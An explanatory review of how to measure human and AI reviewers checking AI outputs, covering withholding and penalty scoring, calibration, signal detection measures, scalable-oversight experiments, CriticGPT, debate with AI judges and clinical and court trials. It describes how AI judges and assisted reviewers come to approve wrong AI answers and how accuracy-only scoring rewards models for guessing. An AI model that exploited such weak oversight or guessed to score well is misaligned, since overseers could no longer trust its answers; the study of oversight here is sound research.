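| Most confident answers kept | Wrong answers, unassisted | Wrong answers, assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 (5%) | 4 (20%) |
| 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| 60 | 11 (18.3%) | 14 (23.3%) |
| 80 | 20 (25%) | 19 (23.8%) |
| 100 | 30 (30%) | 26 (26%) |

The assisted group makes fewer mistakes when reviewers have to judge everything, but the unassisted group makes far fewer when an employer wants only the 40 surest judgments, so the curves cross. The assisted curve is nearly flat, which means these reviewers are almost as likely to be wrong when they feel sure as when they don't.

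Asking reviewers to rate their confidence can change their behavior. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people without AI withheld 36% and 44% of answers in two studies that didn't ask about confidence, but only 17% in one that did. The researchers suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing. A safer order is to let reviewers decide whether to answer, record that decision, and only then ask for a best guess and a confidence rating.

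### Scoring with a penalty

A single score can also combine the two goals, as long as someone decides how bad a wrong answer is. Give one point for a right answer, nothing for a withheld one, and take away k points for a wrong one:

score = right − k × wrong

A reviewer whose chance of being right is p expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than k / (1 + k).

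| Penalty (k) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Unassisted score | Assisted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 72 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −120 | −144 |

Of the 16 extra answers, 12 were right and 4 were wrong, so assistance helps if the penalty is below 3 and hurts if it is above 3.

Ordinary accuracy sets k to zero, which gives people no reason to say "unsure". Jain and colleagues scored "Can't confidently assess" as wrong, so their reviewers would always have done at least as well by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the same kind of scoring rewards AI models for guessing, and they propose stating the penalty for errors. Older SAT exams also took off marks for wrong answers, according to United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps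 Making Up Facts*.

Reviewers need to know the penalty before they start. Both groups in the table score far below zero when k is 9, but nobody had told them to answer only if they were 90% sure. Given the confidence ratings above, the unassisted reviewers could have scored 10 by giving only their 20 surest answers, of which 19 were right and 1 was wrong (19 − 9 × 1). Among the coverage levels shown, the assisted reviewers could not have done better than withholding every answer, because even their surest answers were wrong too often.

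### Whether reviewers know when they are right

Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity are easy to confuse. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers, so that reviewers are right 80% of the time when they say they are "80% sure". Metacognitive sensitivity is the tendency to be more confident when right than when wrong. A common measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is another area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 means no sensitivity and 1 means perfect sensitivity.

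A reviewer who is right on 75% of items and always says "75% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence has no sensitivity, meaning it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so withholding low-confidence answers can't improve their accuracy. A reviewer who says "99% sure" whenever they are right and "98% sure" whenever they are wrong is badly calibrated but could avoid every mistake by withholding any answer below 99%. In the invented confidence ratings, grouped into five bands of 20 answers, the AUC, which measures sensitivity, is 0.72 for unassisted reviewers and 0.56 for assisted ones.

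Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, note that researchers can often correct poor calibration afterwards by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. Poor sensitivity is much harder to fix, because relabeling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that received the same rating.

They also calculated how an AI's sensitivity affects the combined accuracy of a person and an AI. In their model, the two judge separately, and a rule picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given each one's confidence. If the person is always 75% sure and right 75% of the time, their formula gives the pair an accuracy of about 81% when the AI has 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.6. The pair reaches about 85% when the AI has only 70% accuracy but an AUC of 0.9, because the AI's confidence shows when to use the person's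 answer instead.

Li and Steyvers tested the model on 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, and its predictions correlated with the results at r = 0.92. The same held when they swapped the roles and looked at the person's sensitivity. But these people never saw the AI's answers. A reviewer who has read the AI's verdict may base their confidence on it, in which case their confidence is no longer independent evidence of where the AI is wrong.

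### What AI help does to withholding

Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether access to an AI makes people less willing to say "I don't know". In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle. They chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

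In the first experiment, access to the AI reduced withheld answers from 36% to 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, they fell from 44% to 3%. The results of the fourth experiment can be broken down further. Participants in its paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder with every question. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

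| | Withheld | Right | Wrong | Answer precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% | 41% |
| AI, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% | 11% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% | 46% |
| AI, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% | 17% |

With money at stake, people withheld more answers and consulted the AI less, but they still withheld far less often than without AI. Paid participants with the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, though they could have lost nothing by leaving every question blank. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

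We can't infer much about AI help in general from the fall in accuracy, since the researchers picked questions to make the AI fail. The fall in withholding is more informative, but harder to interpret than they suggest. They argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. If an AI has been right about most things someone has asked it, it may be reasonable for them to use its answer to a question about a film. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether withholding falls as much when the advice is usually correct.

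The experiments do show that people didn't notice they were doing badly. Where the researchers measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when people used the AI with no stakes, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Reviewers who are this confident in an AI's mistakes won't escalate them.

### Other evidence on confidence

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people's confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's prediction. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but they were no more accurate than with the prediction alone. People who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt an AI recommendation that conflicted with their own answer, which helps only if their confidence is a good guide to whether they or the AI is right.

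AI help does not always disconnect confidence from accuracy. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), advice made people more accurate, and the researchers found no significant change in how well self-confidence tracked accuracy (p = .154). *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found no significant difference in how well confidence tracked accuracy on a final test. The average AUC was 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group with AI alone. But AUC can only be calculated for people who gave both right and wrong answers, so the researchers had to leave out almost half the participants in these two groups. The remaining data are compatible with an AUC anywhere from 0.14 lower to 0.04 higher in the AI group.

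People's self-confidence can also follow the confidence an AI states. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which this effect lasted even after the AI was gone. The effect can be useful if the AI is cautious. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practiced with a 94% accurate AI and then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Their calibration error fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041. Calibration didn't improve for people who saw well-calibrated probabilities or only the AI's yes-or-no predictions.

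People who saw the cautious display were no better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. They seem largely to have learned to be less confident in general. That would make them withhold more answers under a fixed threshold, but if everyone's confidence moves toward 50%, the ranking of their answers by confidence stays the same, and so does the curve of error against coverage. This kind of training can correct how often reviewers answer without helping them find their mistakes.

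### Conversations with an AI

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a much-cited early success, also included confidence ratings. The paper is about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. The researchers, who worked mainly at Anthropic, an AI company, gave people difficult four-option questions and a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialist exams, and others from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

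| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result for the AI alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted accuracy | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Average confidence, unassisted | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence, assisted | 80% | 75% |
| Calibration error, unassisted | 6 | 17 |
| Calibration error, assisted | 12 | 7 |

This is complementarity on both tasks, but assistance improved calibration only on the stories. Unassisted participants had been underconfident about the stories, and the increase in confidence brought them closer to their real accuracy. They had been well calibrated on the exam questions, and assistance made them overconfident.

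The most confident answers were also wrong more often than their confidence implied. The researchers combined the assisted participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those 84 answers were right, compared with 78% of all 100. Withholding the other 16 answers would therefore have raised answer precision by only three points and lowered accuracy from 78% to about 68%.

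The experiment counted only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each of the two groups of five because that person did far better alone than the others, and better than the AI. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which reviewers in real work usually don't. The researchers said the results were not strong enough to justify using the method where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because people sometimes gave very confident wrong answers.

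In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong (p = .013). A replication with a stronger model found a larger gap, 3.61 against 5.80. On the story questions, the number of messages did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

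They suggest that participants may often have answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. For example, someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others will be right 55% of the time. If they instead defer to an AI that gets 57% of those other questions right, they will be right 74% of the time without checking any of its answers. The scores of 55% and 74% are close to those Bowman and colleagues found.

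The strategy requires people to sense what they know, but not to sense when the AI is wrong. Its benefit disappears once people have no knowledge that the AI lacks. The evidence for the strategy is indirect, because harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

### Confidence after checking

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions most participants would not know the answers to. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or other medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In both experiments, the AI's answer was right on 75% of the questions.

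In the first experiment, 192 participants from Prolific answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model), and then gave a final probability. Half also read an argument for each answer before the conversation. Some participants knew they could earn a bonus if their way of questioning the AI proved useful, but this had no significant effect.

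People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, which was still below the AI's 75% (p = .007). People who hadn't read the arguments reached 69%, significantly below the AI, while those who had read them reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the AI. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they made people more accurate on questions the AI got wrong (p < .001).

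Participants had some ability to detect the AI's errors, since they moved about half as far towards its answer when it was wrong as when it was right, measured in log odds. But they ended up right in only 72 of the 192 conversations where the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, Recchia and colleagues found that the AI had switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40 others, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer by probing it in different ways, or both.

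The arguments also worsened Brier scores, which were 0.376 for people who read them and 0.329 for people who didn't (p = .006). The Brier score depends on both calibration and sensitivity. Recchia and colleagues explain that confidently deferring to the AI scores well when the AI is usually right. A good average score can therefore hide very confident mistakes on items the AI got wrong.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Its 106 participants, all freelancers, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. They were told that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

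The guidance didn't improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it (p = .19). Among the 67 people in the first wave, the guided group did slightly worse, at 72% against 74% (p = .027). In the second wave, where 39 people could earn $15 for each correct answer, the guided group scored 75% against 74% (p = .54). Experts later looked at the guiding questions for the 12 items GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of those questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

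More worryingly, people were on average even more confident in the AI's answer after their research than just after reading it, including when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups and in the wave with bonuses. The written explanations suggest this was because many participants took finding nothing against the AI's answer as a reason to believe it. But finding nothing is weak evidence when a non-expert has only 20 minutes to look. If these people had been allowed to escalate whatever they felt unsure about, their research would have led them to escalate fewer of the AI's mistakes.

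Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but the design can't fully establish it, because a misleading question may lead people to misleading web pages whether or not they have seen an AI's answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to track the confidence of people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer.

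The study also included 10 people who worked without AI, outside the randomized comparison. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but individual scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 4 for the group that saw only the AI's answer. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 assisted participants. This is only a hint, because the group was so small, but it's what one would expect if seeing the AI's answer pulls both weak and strong reviewers towards the AI's accuracy.

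Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help, on questions with two options, and say that one can conclude little from their null results about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. Longer debates between AI models, better guidance, or reviewers with expert knowledge might work better. They also planned the second experiment to detect an improvement of about 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

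## Separating false alarms from misses

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake that can have very different consequences. Suppose a reviewer has to say "yes" if an item has a defect, such as a bug, a tumor or a false statement, and "no" if it doesn't. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer says "yes" | Reviewer says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Item has a defect | Hit | Miss |
| Item has no defect | False alarm | Correct rejection |

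Three ratios summarize them.

- Sensitivity is the share of defective items that get a "yes": hits / (hits + misses). Machine-learning researchers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of sound items that get a "no": correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms).
- Positive predictive value is the share of "yes" answers that are correct: hits / (hits + false alarms).

Machine-learning researchers use "precision" in another sense, to mean positive predictive value. This differs from answer precision, which also counts "no" answers.

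### Rare defects

Sensitivity is measured only on defective items and specificity only on items without defects, so neither depends on how common defects are, but predictive value does. The next table shows the results for a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity who checks three batches of 1,000 items.

| Defective items | Hits | False alarms | Predictive value | Accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "no" |
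|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 88.9% | 85% | 50% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47.1% | 89% | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 89.9% | 99% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every batch, but in the last one more than nine out of ten alarms are false. Accuracy rises slightly in that batch, but someone could easily score higher by flagging nothing, without looking at the items.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people compared pairs of photographs. Participants missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs showed two different people, and nearly 50% when only a tenth did. A study with equal numbers of sound and defective items can therefore overstate both predictive value and sensitivity in ordinary work.

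### Discrimination and the criterion

Reviewers can find more defects just by saying "yes" more often. Signal detection theory distinguishes this from an improvement in skill. In the simplest version, which *Beyond detection rate* describes, each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a defect. Defective items give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, and some sound items give more than some defective ones. The reviewer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

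Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. Both can be calculated from the hit rate (sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the reviewer in the last table, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and c is 0.22. A positive c means the reviewer needs fairly strong evidence before saying "yes".

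If a reviewer catches all five defects in a short test, the hit rate is 100% and its z-score is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a common correction that adds half a hit and one defect, giving 5.5 / 6, or 92%. The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width. If they don't, a change of criterion alone can alter d′, so a small rise in d′ is only weak evidence of better discrimination.

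### Two ways to raise accuracy

Suppose one item in ten is defective, and unassisted reviewers have a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0. Assistant A helps them tell sound items from defective ones, which raises d′ to 2.2. Assistant B doesn't change d′ but makes them more reluctant to say "yes", perhaps because it reassures them about nearly every item.

| Per 1,000 items | Unassisted | Assistant A | Assistant B |
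|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hits (out of 100 defects) | 77 | 86 | 60 |
| False alarms (out of 900 sound items) | 204 | 122 | 95 |
| Predictive value | 27% | 41% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 77.3% | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy if half the items were defective | 77.3% | 86.4% | 74.7% |

Reviewers with assistant B miss 40 defects instead of 23, even though the two assistants look about equally good on accuracy and predictive value. The reviewers' accuracy rises with assistant B only because sound items outnumber defective ones nine to one, so the false alarms they avoid outnumber the extra misses. If half the items were defective, assistant B would make reviewers less accurate.

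The opposite can happen where defects are common. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a paper on an AI model that assesses damaged buildings, points out that if a test set contains many unsafe buildings, saying "unsafe" more readily can raise the model's accuracy even if it gets worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

A strict criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best one. The reviewer should say "yes" only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a defective item as from a sound one, where

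β = (share of sound items / share of defective items) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

If a correct answer is worth the same on every item, β is 9 in this example. For reviewers with a d′ of 1.5, the best c is then ln(9) / 1.5 = 1.46. They would reach an accuracy of 91.2%, higher than with either assistant, but would find only 24 of the 100 defects. An employer who rewarded accuracy alone would therefore be encouraging them to miss most defects. If getting a defective item right matters nine times as much as getting a sound one right, β is 1 and the best c is 0.

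The theory can also describe how well people tell an assistant's right verdicts from its wrong ones, where "yes" now means accepting the verdict. In the running example, assisted reviewers accept 95% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones, so their d′ is 0.80 and their c is −1.24. Unassisted reviewers never see the verdicts, but their own answers match 75% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 0.

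So assistance makes reviewers' answers a worse guide to where the AI is wrong, even though it raises their accuracy. The whole gain comes from reviewers being more willing to agree with an assistant that is usually right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a general model, in which accepting more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person but can hurt performance when the AI is less accurate.

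### Experiments that measured both

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, found an example of each effect. They asked people without medical training to look for cancers in 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained one. Most participants had a simulated AI that drew a red box around suspicious areas. Every version of the AI wrongly marked 47 of the 188 healthy images, but the versions differed in how many cancers they marked.

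The best version of the AI marked 10 of the 12 cancers correctly. It raised d′ compared with no aid, and c did not change significantly. The worst version marked only 4 correctly. People who didn't know how poor it was had about the same d′ as people without an aid, but they became more reluctant to report a cancer. They therefore made fewer false alarms, and their predictive value rose. A hospital that tracked only those two measures would have concluded that the worst version was helping.

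When Kunar and colleagues told people that the worst version of the AI found only a third of cancers, those people no longer differed significantly on any measure from people without an aid. The researchers present the general rise in false alarms among people who knew the AI's accuracy as a harm of transparency. But ignoring an aid this bad seems quite sensible, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have done so.

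In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, people judged 160 pairs of faces, including 16 mismatches, with help from a face-recognition system that was right on every pair. One group saw the system's similarity score for each pair, and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by almost the same amount at telling matches from mismatches, but the group shown only the verdict was more inclined to say "match" and so missed more mismatches. At a border, a missed mismatch could let someone through on another person's passport.

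The researchers describe this as a shift caused by the bare verdict, but a third group, which had no computer help, had about the same criterion as the bare-verdict group. The similarity score seems to have reduced a bias that people already had because most of the pairs matched. It did so even for the first judgment of each pair, which people made before seeing the system's output.

The same check is useful for evaluating training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session that taught analysts to spot AI-generated images using 50 AI-generated examples and only 7 real ones. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 (p = .003). Their shift towards answering "AI", which the unbalanced examples could have encouraged, was small and not statistically significant (p = .230).

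### Breast cancer screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial to report false alarms and misses separately. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of mammography screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

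| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Sensitivity was significantly higher with the AI (p = .031), and the false-alarm rate was no higher. A change of criterion can't easily explain this. Calculated from the published rates, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. If the control group had matched the AI group's 80.5% sensitivity just by calling back more women, its false-alarm rate would have risen from 1.5% to about 2.6%.

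The trial compares two ways of running a screening program, not the same radiologists with and without AI. The AI group also used fewer human readings, which makes the result more impressive.

The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many cancers the scans contained. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more, but doctors diagnosed only 0.2 fewer afterwards, a difference that was not significant (p = .41). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed during the follow-up period without the AI. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, while others might never have caused harm.

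The same figures show that predictive value can be low even when specificity is very high. Because fewer than 1 woman in 100 had a cancer, only about 30% of positive results were correct with the AI and about 25% without it.

### Court review

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* covers Los Angeles debt cases, in which the defects were missing or inconsistent paperwork. Theodora Worledge and colleagues at Stanford had 66 law students each review 12 cases against seven legal requirements, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each requirement and quoted the relevant documents.

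Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with about 88% without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points (the paper's headline figure of 6.0% is the relative gain). They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. The researchers then grouped the defects by severity. The d′ values below are calculated from their published rates.

| Consequence of the defect | Defective cases (out of 204) | Correctly rejected, without → with AI | Correctly accepted, without → with AI | d′, without → with AI |
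|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment should be refused | 11 | 73% → 82% | 82% → 91% | 1.5 → 2.3 |
| Amount should be reduced | 18 | 61% → 94% | 93% → 91% | 1.8 → 2.9 |
| Papers should be amended | 44 | 86% → 89% | 69% → 82% | 1.6 → 2.1 |

Discrimination improved in all three groups, so the students weren't simply accepting or rejecting more. But the evidence about misses rests on few cases. The rise from 73% to 82% is one more defect found out of 11, and the rise from 86% to 89% is one more out of 44. Only the middle row shows a sizable gain in defects found, from 11 to 17 out of 18. In the other two rows, nearly all the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. For example, when defects called for an amendment, students with the assistant wrongly rejected about 21 fewer cases and found one more defect.

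Two of the seven requirements had no defects. The paper lists a sensitivity of zero for these, but it is undefined because there was nothing to find. The website also counted unfinished requirements as satisfied, so if a student ran out of time on a defective one, it counted as a miss. This probably happened more often to the slower, unassisted group.

Accuracy would be a particularly bad guide to the most serious defects. Someone who accepted every case would be right on 193 of the 204, or 94.6%, while students with the assistant were right on 90%. The Los Angeles court came close to accepting every case. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, it rejected none on the requirements the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have led to refusal. It missed all six but was still right on 93.5% of the cases.

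Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On each requirement, though, they followed a wrong recommendation in a few cases that an unassisted student had got right.

The students were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published accuracies imply that the assistant made roughly 100 mistakes and the assisted students roughly 90. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they must also have overruled it when it was right about 40 times or more.

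### Real bugs and invented ones

An assistant that points out problems can be tuned to report more or fewer of them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied this tradeoff in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code. They paid experienced programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then compared critiques by people, by models, and by people who started from CriticGPT's draft.

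CriticGPT found many more of the hidden bugs than the human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and more trivial complaints. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could trade missed bugs against invented ones by adjusting how strongly the system favored long critiques. They compared this to the tradeoff between sensitivity and predictive value, and said they didn't know which balance would be best for training AI models.

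People working with CriticGPT struck a better balance between finding bugs and inventing them than CriticGPT could alone. They found about as many bugs and reported fewer invented ones, mainly because they deleted some of its comments. They added comments of their own less often. This improved the critiques, but the experiment couldn't measure specificity in the usual sense, the share of sound programs that reviewers approve, because the code in these tests always contained a known bug.

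In another test, closer to ordinary conditions, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious. So about three-quarters of the alarms didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. Checking them may still be a good use of a reviewer's time, since second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

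Whether an AI assistant should risk more false alarms or more misses depends partly on which ones people can correct more easily. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators draw boxes around faces in videos so the faces could be blurred. One group worked alone, one had a "restrained" AI that suggested only boxes it was confident about, and one had a "zealous" AI that suggested many more. Annotators with the zealous AI finished faster and missed fewer faces. They could delete a false box in two clicks, but adding a missing one could mean adjusting it over many frames. This advantage might not carry over to fact-checking, where rejecting a false alarm can take as much research as finding a real error.

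### AI judges that agree too often

Similar problems arise when the reviewer is an AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used only AI models as judges. A stronger model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In "consultancy", the judge saw only the proposer's arguments. In "debate", it also saw the response of a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposer.

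With one pair of models, the proposer was right 60.8% of the time. A judge that agreed with every solution would therefore score 60.8% accuracy without catching any mistakes. Consultancy tends to push judges towards agreement, so the researchers thought accuracy would overstate its performance and used macro-F1 instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of predictive value and sensitivity, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for correct solutions with the F1 for incorrect ones. The judge that always agrees gets 75.6% for the first and zero for the second, so its macro-F1 is 37.8%.

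Another debate researcher objected that macro-F1 has a bias of its own. Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. The judge who approves half of the solutions gets a macro-F1 of 50%, while the judge who approves 90% gets about 40%. Debate could therefore have looked better just because it made judges approve solutions less often.

The researchers accepted the point and recalculated their results with Youden's J:

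J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is zero for any judge whose answers are unrelated to the truth, whether it guesses or always agrees. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives the same information on a more familiar scale. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points for the three pairs of models where it had raised macro-F1. For the other two pairs, it made no clear difference on either measure. The objection was correct, but the original finding still holds when measured by balanced accuracy.

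Ordinary accuracy rose less on those three pairs, by 8 to 11 points, because debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions, which were the minority. Debate doesn't always reduce wrong approvals. In an earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako, different AI judges approved 30% of wrong solutions to coding problems when they saw only the solutions, and 90% after a debate between two models that each defended its own solution. AI judges may also wrongly reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that longer records of a model's reasoning make AI overseers do this more often, without necessarily making them worse at telling right from wrong.

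*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal argument for J. Developers often use a judge to compare two models' rates of misbehavior. The measured difference between the rates is J times the real difference, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the real difference. In one example, two judges each check 1,000 outputs, of which 83 break a safety rule.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
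|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and it is better for comparing models. But J depends on the criterion as well as on discrimination. In the earlier example, assistant B lowers J from 0.55 to 0.49 without changing d′. With violations this rare, J also gives one miss the same weight as 11 false alarms. Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. If each false alarm takes an hour of an expert's time and a missed violation does little harm, B could be the better choice.

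## Measuring the errors reviewers share with the AI

A miss or a false alarm does more damage when the reviewer and the AI both make it, because then neither corrects the other. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) estimates how often this happens by multiplying error rates, which is accurate only if the two make their mistakes independently. If a researcher catches 80% of hazards, an AI catches 70%, and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the hazards. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, both would miss 11.5%, nearly twice as many.

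### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

In the running example, the assistant's verdicts are right 85% of the time. A reviewer who judges the claims without seeing those verdicts agrees with the assistant on 67.5 claims out of 100. Both are right on 63.75 of them (85 × 0.75) and both are wrong on 3.75 (15 × 0.25), so when they agree, their shared answer is right 94.4% of the time.

Assisted reviewers agree with the AI much more often, on 92.75 claims. The reviewer and the AI are both right on 80.75 of these and both wrong on 12, so their shared answer is right only 87.1% of the time. Agreement from an assisted reviewer raises the chance that the verdict is right by about 2 points, compared with 9.4 points for an independent reviewer.

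This makes rising agreement hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

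### Errors that were already there, and errors adopted from the AI

A reviewer and an AI can make the same error even when the reviewer hasn't seen the AI's answer, because some items, such as blurred scans, can mislead both of them. A reviewer can also adopt an error after seeing the AI's wrong answer, either by giving up a right answer or by never reaching one. Removing the AI would prevent only the adopted errors.

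If people answer before they see the AI's output, researchers can sort the errors one by one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lists the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, AI answer and final answer. If all three are wrong, the person and the AI already shared the error, but if only the first answer is right, the person adopted the error after seeing the AI's output.

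The sorting slightly understates the AI's contribution to errors. A reviewer whose first answer is wrong might have noticed the mistake on a second look, but stops looking after seeing the AI give the same answer. The case is then sorted as wrong-wrong-wrong, even though the AI helped keep the error in place.

An unassisted group allows a similar comparison of averages. In the running example, unassisted reviewers are wrong on 3.75 of the 15 AI-wrong claims and assisted reviewers on 12. The difference, 8.25 claims, is the number of adopted errors minus any errors on these claims that the assistant led people to correct.

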